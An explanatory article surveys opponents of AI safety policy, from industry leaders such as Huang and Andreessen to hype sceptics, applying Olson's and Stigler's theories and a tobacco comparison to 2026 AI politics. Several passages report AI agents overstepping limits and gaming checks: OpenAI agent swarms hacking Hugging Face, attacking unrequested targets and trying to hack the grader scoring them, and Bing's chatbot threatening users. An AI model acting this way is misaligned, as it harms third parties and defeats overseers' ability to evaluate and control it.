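# Opponents of AI safety policy: industry leaders who dismiss the danger and critics who expect the hype to fade

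## What does it mean to oppose AI safety, and who does?

AI safety policy is the laws and official rules that governments use to try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Typical measures are compulsory testing, incident reporting and limits on the release of a system. They address catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, large-scale destruction or a permanent loss of human control. Safety advocates campaign for such rules, and two main groups resist them. Industry opponents are company leaders, investors and their lobbies, who expect AI to matter greatly and reject the case for these rules. Hype sceptics are critics who think the industry overstates AI's abilities or economic value and expect the excitement to collapse.

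The argument reached the centre of American politics in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. In the previous two months, both companies had disclosed unapproved behaviour by their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

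### What safety rules ask for

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, is a concrete example of AI safety policy. It covers frontier models, a term that usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the text in AGORA, defines them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

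That threshold is far lower than human extinction. An unsupervised AI cyberattack that caused two billion dollars in damage would meet it, and people can think such an attack is possible without believing in superintelligence.

Most of the duties involve writing things down and publishing them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, it must also release a summary of its risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024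 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Other proposals go much further. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move too slowly for the technology. He wants the US government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause in AI development, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. "Opposing AI safety policy" can therefore mean opposing a disclosure law or opposing a worldwide halt, and many people who oppose a halt don't object to disclosure.

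### Two questions that sort the positions

Most of the people in the dispute can be sorted by whether they think AI's effects will be very large within a decade or so and whether they think binding rules should target catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates answer yes to both questions. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped start the current era of AI, has repeatedly warned of existential danger from a model that surpasses human intelligence and acts autonomously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a paper on how superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s.

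Industry opponents also expect AI to bring enormous change, but they argue against regulating it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has likened AI regulation to Prohibition. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most of the industry, and argues that no company should ask the government for more regulation. They and their allies argue that AI will bring medical and economic gains, and that rules would delay those gains or hand them to China.

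Hype sceptics doubt the premise of AI safety policy. The journalist Ed Zitron is among the most thorough. Kelsey Piper, in a hostile summary quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, wrote that he doubts that AI has any uses, that those uses have economic value, that the revenue figures are real, and that the planned infrastructure will be built at all. Someone with these doubts has little reason to want a law against AI catastrophe, though this is inferred from his views on the product, not from a position on any bill. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are milder. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Benjamin Riley, himself a sceptic, wrote in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a friendly survey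 of the sceptics, that Narayanan and Kapoor's school wants evidence and regulation of particular uses, as with other technologies, and less worry about social collapse.

Someone can doubt the technology and still support regulating it, however. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are wildly overrated and that human-level AI will not come soon, but he also wants substantive regulation and a global treaty. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models, but "I wouldn’t bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he is wrong would justify preparing at once, since treaties tend to take a decade.

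Critics of AI's present harms form a separate group. It includes Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. These critics care about biased hiring and policing software, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they want binding, often strict rules. Some of them object to focusing on catastrophe because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

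| | Binding rules should target catastrophic risk | Binding rules should have other targets, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Very large effects within about a decade** | Safety advocates (Hinton, Kokotajlo) | Industry opponents (Andreessen, Huang) |
| **Smaller or slower effects** | Hype sceptics who want precautions (Marcus) | Other hype sceptics (Zitron, Narayanan and Kapoor); many critics of present harms (Gebru) |

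### Who fits badly

The grid covers how large AI's effects will be, and they could be large without superintelligence. A person can promise that AI will remake the economy while arguing that safety rules are unnecessary because superintelligence is remote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came near this position in mid-2025, when he described the coming advances as gradual and manageable. Two years earlier, he had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Senate that he favoured regulating powerful models. After the Hugging Face attack, he agreed with Amodei that development should slow.

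Narayanan does not fit neatly in the bottom row. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, cites an interview in which he expects AI to automate much of what human workers do, and questions whether that should be called normal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already replied that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their disagreement with safety advocates is therefore about speed and loss of control, and much less about how large AI's effects will eventually be. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, is also hard to place. Riley puts him close to the sceptics because he has a low opinion of language models, while *Doomers and boosters*, a September 2026 guide in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, mentions him alongside the accelerationists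 because he dismisses warnings of existential danger.

Companies do not fit neatly into one category either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to found Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation, while Altman now backs a slower pace. Elon Musk puts the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent and has called for proactive regulation, but he has also founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect a president who refuses to slow the industry down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks the real danger is AI in the hands of a few firms, yet has signalled that Meta may keep its own most powerful models closed. Some of this is no doubt opportunism, but the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) suggests a less cynical explanation, that many of the main players believe both that AI is dangerous enough to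 slow down and that America must win a race to build it. Those beliefs support opposing policies, so a person who holds both will look inconsistent under any classification.

Views on AI safety also don't divide neatly by party. Stephen Bannon, once Trump's strategist, appeared at the same Washington conference as Sanders to demand restrictions on AI. Both men are very concerned about job losses and the power of technology companies, so they can side with safety advocates without sharing all of their reasons.

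### Earlier maps

Writers have been sorting this dispute into camps since at least 2023, and their categories go out of date quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) responded by grouping critics by whether they feared killer robots, job loss, bias, loss of privacy, or threats to national security. Its two reporters disagreed. Reed Albergotti thought that preventing AI's development would in effect halt technological progress. Louise Matsakis traced the most extreme warnings to effective altruism, a small, well-funded subculture whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Because the article grouped people by their fears, it had no category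 for those who were unafraid, and it gave only one sentence to those who wanted to race ahead.

Six months later, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders sorted the field by motive into three groups: doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who fight present injustices and with whom the two writers sided; and warriors, who talk of national security and competition with China. They thought some warriors were sincere and others wanted money. They placed Altman and Zuckerberg among the warriors but described both as asking for regulation, of a costly kind that would burden start-ups more than incumbents, while investors in smaller firms fought it. By March 2026, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) described a different divide, with industry lobbyists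 on one side and consumers, advocates and some industry associations on the other, after Trump ordered the federal government to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them.

The split between doomsayers and reformers had meanwhile become a cliché, "AI safety" against "AI ethics". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that this division is too simple, though it does find real differences. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance of this near zero for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to prioritize the good of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both camps distrust technology companies to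 police themselves, and they support many of the same policy proposals. A critic who says that talk of extinction serves corporate interests may therefore support the same bill as someone who fears extinction. The paper also lists many groups that belong to neither camp, from open-source developers to the effective accelerationists ("e/acc"), who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton distinguished people who think AI "is fake and sucks" from those, including himself, who think it is "real and dangerous". He said the first camp believes that language models cannot lead to superintelligence, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the companies will probably never recover their investment. Riley replied that there are at least nine groups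 of sceptics, including cognitive scientists, linguists, artists, teachers, the Princeton school and a "neo-Luddite wing" around Zitron, and argued that only the last came close to Newton's description. Riley's account of who the sceptics are is more convincing than Newton's. Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley classed as a "technical" sceptic, thought the label sounded right, whereas Marcus protested that Newton had attributed to him views he does not hold. Newton's division also covers only critics of AI, so it leaves out people like Andreessen, who thinks AI is real and wonderful.

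The grid above most closely resembles the "AI triad" of Harvard's Jonathan Zittrain, which Tech Policy Press' *The age of AI anxiety and the hope of democratic resistance* describes. The triad consists of accelerationists, safetyists and sceptics. It would group Marcus and Zitron together as sceptics, but the grid distinguishes them because it records views on rules and views on the technology separately.

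### The trouble with the label

Almost nobody claims to oppose AI safety. When Andreessen Horowitz announced in December 2023 that it would start donating to politicians, co-founder Ben Horowitz described the goal as an "optimistic technology-enabled future", as quoted in Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). The firm would oppose candidates who wanted to "choke off important technologies". The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a partisan newsletter piece, presents its side as defenders of a "free and open playing field" against would-be gatekeepers. Others object more to hasty regulation than to regulation itself. Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* describes a debate between the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni and the safety advocate Max Tegmark. Etzioni agreed that AI needs regulation, then told the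 moderator that he was terrified of what frightened politicians would do with it.

Each side also has unkind names for the other. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. On the safety side, Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Denialism* (2021) compares doubt about AI risk to other kinds of scepticism towards science and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Calling doubt "denial" assumes that the doubters are wrong. The entry *AI Risk Skepticism* on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, defines scepticism more fairly as the view that people overstate or misunderstand the dangers from AI systems' own behaviour. The word "safety" is also disputed. Bristow and colleagues point out that if it refers only to extinction, a biased policing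 system does not count as a safety problem for the people it harms. "Opponent" is accurate only if the writer says what the person opposes, such as SB 1047 or any binding rule on catastrophic risk.

An "interest group" is an organised body that tries to influence policy for people who share a stake or a cause. The term suits the industry opponents well, because they have lobbyists, a shared financial stake and, since 2023, a growing operation for spending on elections. Hype sceptics have little of this. Riley's survey names some thirty people, nearly all academics, teachers, writers and programmers, and only one organisation that the critics built for themselves, DAIR, the research non-profit that Gebru founded. They write books, newsletters and papers, and they depend on journalists to call them. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the best-known hype sceptics,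 complains that journalists seldom do. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published in Prospect in autumn 2026, she objects that news coverage presents people inside the industry as the experts, whether they are boasting about AI or warning about it, and puts the industry's critics in the "sceptics box".

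## Why would an industry organise against rules on AI risk?

Since the 1960s, economists have had a general explanation of why some groups organise, as the industry opponents of AI rules have, while others with as much at stake in total do not.

### Few firms, many people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily organise to defend it. Political scientists had tended to assume that they would. Arthur Bentley, whose 1908 book shaped the field, described a town in which a few owners of heavy wagons damage the public roads. He thought the taxpayers were bound to win eventually, even if many had never heard of the dispute.

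Olson (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *collective action*, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide the outcome. Self-interested farmers therefore keep their money. Small groups can escape this problem. If an industry consists of two equal firms, each receives half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, and each notices what the other does, so they can bargain. In a group of a million, each member receives a millionth of the benefit, and nobody notices when one drops out.

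Olson found that when large groups do organise, they usually rely on "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. The American Medical Association gave its members journals and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services. Consumers and taxpayers rarely have comparable incentives. Businesses often don't need them, because their groups are small. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A large firm with a political interest of its own, which Olson called a "group of one", can simply hire a lobbyist.

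George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used this reasoning in 1971 to explain regulation. *The theory of economic regulation* argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers. He added that voters have little reason to spend time learning about a policy that loses them only a few dollars. Import quotas on oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler thought that an informed public would have voted them down. But a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes determined enemies of them, while the people he protects hardly notice.

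Stigler's evidence was weaker than his fame suggests. He showed that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for lorries where farmers owned many of them and where they posed less of a threat to railways. His tests on the licensing of occupations gave mixed results, which he admitted were not robust. A later, admiring essay in ProMarket lists his famous line first among his article's overclaims.

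### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety rule would cost one AI company $500 million and be worth $5 to each of 260 million American adults. The total benefit would be $1.3 billion, which is $800 million more than the cost.

Suppose also that a $20 million campaign for or against the rule shifts its chance of passing by ten percentage points. For the company, a ten-point better chance of avoiding a $500 million loss is worth $50 million, so it can expect to come out $30 million ahead without anyone else's help.

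A campaign in favour of the rule would be an even better bargain for the public, since ten points on $1.3 billion is worth $130 million. Each adult would pay about 8 cents for an expected gain of 50 cents. But nobody can make them pay. An adult who keeps her 8 cents still benefits if the rule passes, and her contribution has no noticeable effect on its chances. If she paid for the whole campaign herself, she would spend $20 million to gain 50 cents. Only the company lobbies, therefore, although the public has more to gain in total.

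If ten companies shared the cost of the rule equally, each would stand to lose $50 million. The campaign would be worth only $5 million to each of them, so none would fund the full $20 million alone. Together they could pay $2 million each, and ten chief executives are a small enough group to agree on that easily.

The $5 is the least realistic number in this example. A rule against catastrophic risk gives most people only a somewhat lower chance of disaster, which they can't see, but someone who fears that AI will kill her children would value it at far more than $5. Olson's reasoning still largely applies to her, because her donation would be one among millions. But a very rich person who shares her fear can pay for a campaign by himself, so he is in effect another group of one.

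### How well the theory fits AI

Election money in 2026 did come from very few people. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces more than $180 million to a small set of companies, executives and investors, though that total includes Anthropic, which wants stricter rules. The main fund opposing stricter rules is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), it was the industry's main voice in the midterm races in February. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft made ordinary donations to both parties through their own committees, and Nvidia had no committee. Olson expected something like this, because once the member who wants a result most has paid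 for it, the others get it free, but he would not have expected the companies that held back to be so much larger than the investors who paid.

The theory is less able to explain the split inside the industry. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival group, Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes the resulting contest between two networks of super PACs, one linked to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI. OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic supports state laws such as California's. The theory could still hold if Anthropic expects rules to hurt its rivals more. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, even uses Olson and Stigler to argue against new technology laws, arguing that the largest firms would end up shaping them. But if the theory can explain both a company that fights a rule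 and a company that asks for one, it can predict that firms will organise but not which side they will take.

Olson also saw a limit to business power. He thought a small group usually wins on narrow questions, where it is the only organised force, but is "less formidable" on questions that divide the whole nation. He noted that American business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare.

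AI is no longer a narrow question. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) recounts how Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to override the states' AI rules in 2025, and how resistance from both parties defeated him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the industry's super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Quieter kinds of influence may survive public hostility better. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that capture often works through the industry's greater expertise, officials who move between government and business, and the power to set the agenda.

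### Doubt as a political tool

Stigler remarked that an industry must scatter the votes against it through "expensive programs to educate (or uneducate)" the people concerned. Cigarette makers ran the best-known such programme. In December 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking causes cancer, their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. In early 1954, they set up a research committee on the advice of John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that funding science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, and the committee's work helped keep a controversy going among scientists. In 1969 a tobacco executive described the method in a memo: "Doubt is our product". NYU's *Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of the history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the industry recruited eminent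 scientists to supply that doubt, beginning with the physicist Frederick Seitz.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute distinguished two kinds of doubt by the speaker's aim. Intellectual sceptics want to understand the subject better. Politicised sceptics voice doubt in public to achieve something else, such as preventing a law. One statement can serve both purposes. A politicised sceptic may still be correct, and Baum took no position on whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. He allowed that politicised scepticism could do good by stopping a harmful regulation, though he thought its history gave little reason to expect this.

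Baum describes the tobacco strategy as telling officials and the public that the science is unsettled and that regulation must therefore wait. Businesses and ideological opponents of regulation later used it to resist rules on acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals.

Baum also found that AI researchers may play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and budget, a motive that has little to do with regulation. Researchers made grand promises in the field's early decades and lost funding when the results disappointed. After a critical report in 1973, for instance, the British government's research council slashed its support. Academics who remember such collapses, known as AI winters, could therefore make much the same arguments as lobbyists without any company paying them.

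In 2018 Baum saw only hints of politicised scepticism. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and few sceptics attacked their opponents personally. He mentioned one exception, Oren Etzioni, who quoted a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and then apologised. Baum's companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), also found only hints of corporate misinformation, but warned that AI's profitability could bring much more.

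Baum named several conditions that would make politicisation likely, and four of them are easy to check:

- **Profit at stake.** By early 2026 the industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure, as the Los Angeles Times reported, so a rule that delayed a product could cost a great deal.
- **Existing doubt to draw on.** Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote members of Congress, Governor Newsom, Narayanan and Kapoor, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, all of whom thought the evidence for some AI risks too thin to act on.
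- **Lasting uncertainty.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that some experts thought large-scale harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.
- **Dislike of regulation.** Leading the Future's spokesman warned in 2026 against "extreme ideological gatekeepers", although he also said that the group wanted a national regulatory framework.

The advertising has also begun. Leading the Future planned to talk about the economy and immigration, and its advertisements need not mention AI at all. Such a campaign tries to elect friendly politicians, whereas Baum had in mind advertising that would persuade people that superintelligence is a fantasy.

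The attacks have also become more personal. The same group ran advertisements against Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, over his past work at Palantir, whose technology immigration authorities use in deportations. Current and former Palantir employees called the advertising highly deceptive. Hard campaigning against politicians is nothing new, however. David Sacks came closer to what Baum feared when he used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", because he discredited the people who warn of catastrophe without addressing their reasons.

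Baum was right that money would arrive once regulation threatened profits, but most of it has gone into elections. It is much harder to establish whether the industry's public doubts are also politicised, in his sense, because that depends on what the speakers privately believe. In the case of tobacco companies, internal documents revealed this.

### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues give their readers a quiz made up of three passages that call for better evidence before anyone acts, two of them with the subject blacked out. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill. The passages sound alike, but this doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong or insincere, because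 asking for better evidence is reasonable when the evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context.

A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they publicly stressed the uncertainty. *The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts". An AI catastrophe that kills millions is a forecast, and someone who doubts it is not concealing known deaths.

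Fossil fuels make a better comparison, because oil companies also disputed a forecast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how the energy industry's internal simulations predicted possibly irreversible harm from climate change. But Baum points out that the core of climate science is simple physics that can be demonstrated in a laboratory, whereas forecasts about superintelligence depend on disputed ideas about intelligence. An honest sceptic therefore has more room for doubt about AI than about warming. There is less room for doubt about unapproved AI cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents have already hacked Hugging Face.

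A second difference is that several leading AI companies voice the warning themselves. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, considers this the reverse of the tobacco strategy. He argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and will trust the companies to control what they have built. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives backed the March 2023 call for a pause while Europe was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed the pause.

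The timing suggests such a plan, but Kayser-Bril cites no document that reveals one, and he doubts that the executives ever secretly agreed on one. His theory also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic has spent millions on candidates who would regulate it more strictly. A company that wanted only to distract legislators could have done so for less. Baum had foreseen a milder version, in which companies express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

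The tobacco comparison is more useful as a guide to what companies can do with information. Tobacco firms knew more about their product than any regulator did, as AI companies do now. Casper and colleagues complain that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology firms restrict access to data that policymakers need, and that academic norms about disclosing industry funding are lax. For example, Casper and colleagues report that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies, including Meta.

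A 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company acknowledged that voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Tobacco companies promoted such agreements anyway, because the agreements headed off binding rules and gave the companies access to governments. Many AI companies have also made voluntary promises, by publishing safety frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to them, but recommends that outsiders verify what they say.

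The report also describes how weak federal rules on cigarettes overrode stronger state efforts. The first federal warning, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", while a bill in South Dakota would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. AI super PACs now want federal law to override the states too, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state rules as one of their main aims.

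Governments still have to decide how much evidence to demand before they act. Rules based on weak evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to prevent the harm. To address part of this dilemma, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict what companies may build from rules that make them document and report what they find. They argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt reporting rules soon. The distinction also offers a fair way to judge a company that says it is too early to regulate. Compulsory incident reporting would help produce the evidence the company asks for, so if the company opposes even that, its request for more evidence deserves much less trust.

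## What do industry leaders who reject the danger argue?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is among the bluntest of the executives who demand better evidence of danger. In a television interview in September 2026, he said that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that people who warned of it were frightening the public without scientific basis. By then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had spoken in favour of slowing down.

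### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the argument, was a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Both men were describing future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models might do a lot of damage by hacking but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction.

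Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his shares would have vested after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was worried about what it would do as the pressure to win increased.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei brought a policy proposal into the row with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hit targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to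 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He did not propose halting training.

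Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path, according to Financial Express. Their support was weaker than it sounded. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's comment named no policy.

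Huang had already responded to Coxon. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry had products to launch, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after Amodei's essay, and President Trump also opposed one. Huang gave his "0%" figure on 18 September, in the interview described in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He explained himself most fully on 23 September, in a nearly two-hour podcast with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. A day later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) contrasted his remarks with the warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations.

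### How the position developed

Zuckerberg made a similar complaint nine years earlier, in July 2017, when he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen argued that fear of a murderous AI was a category error, because AI is mathematics and code and has none of the drives that evolution gave living things. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he presented AI as a way to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, and he described deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, as "a form of murder".

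In 2026, Huang at first objected mostly to the effects of pessimism. In January he said on a podcast that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", and he asked why they were lobbying governments for rules that would "suffocate startups" (Gizmodo, *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*). He was somewhat gentler in May, when he accused fellow chief executives of thinking they know everything but granted that they meant well and that guard rails were worth advocating (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). By July he was telling policymakers that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and "science fiction", and that they should not restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialised (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*).

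By September one such scenario had happened, at least on a small scale, and Huang's argument changed. He told CBS that safety concerns were legitimate (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). He now talked more about who should deal with unsafe AI, and his answer was the courts and the engineers who build it.

### How the leaders differ

Industry opponents of safety rules disagree about how powerful AI will become. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence and that superintelligence is therefore a distant problem. Huang leans toward a similar view. He said on the January podcast that no researcher had a reasonable chance of creating a "God AI" with supreme understanding of every field.

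Zuckerberg predicts in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He expects it to be good for them as long as everyone has it. He also accepts many of the dangers that safety advocates list. Sunnetci (2026) notes in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* that he acknowledged cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, government surveillance and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

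Zuckerberg's safeguard is a balance of power among many people and several competing AI systems. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly in court, but if everybody had one, justice would improve. The comparison works for disputes in which both sides can answer each other, but less well for a pathogen, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and millions of well-equipped defenders may be too late. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, since he also wants tighter regulation of the physical production of dangerous materials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*. He would also give Meta's independent board the authority to approve safety criteria for new models.

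Huang and Zuckerberg therefore reach the same conclusion about a slowdown from different premises. If superintelligence turned out to be close, Huang would have to rethink much of his case, but Zuckerberg would not.

All of these men have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, was worth $5.3 trillion at the time of the CBS interview, and Huang's fortune was $182 billion. His remedy for unsafe AI would also sell chips, because he thinks the computing power that labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold. Meta has a capital budget of $145 billion for 2026, most of it for data centres, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. Andreessen's firm announced in January 2026 that it had raised more than $15 billion for new funds.

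When CBS asked Huang why Americans should trust him, he said that Nvidia's success depends on safe products. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he spent more time explaining why particular fears are mistaken.

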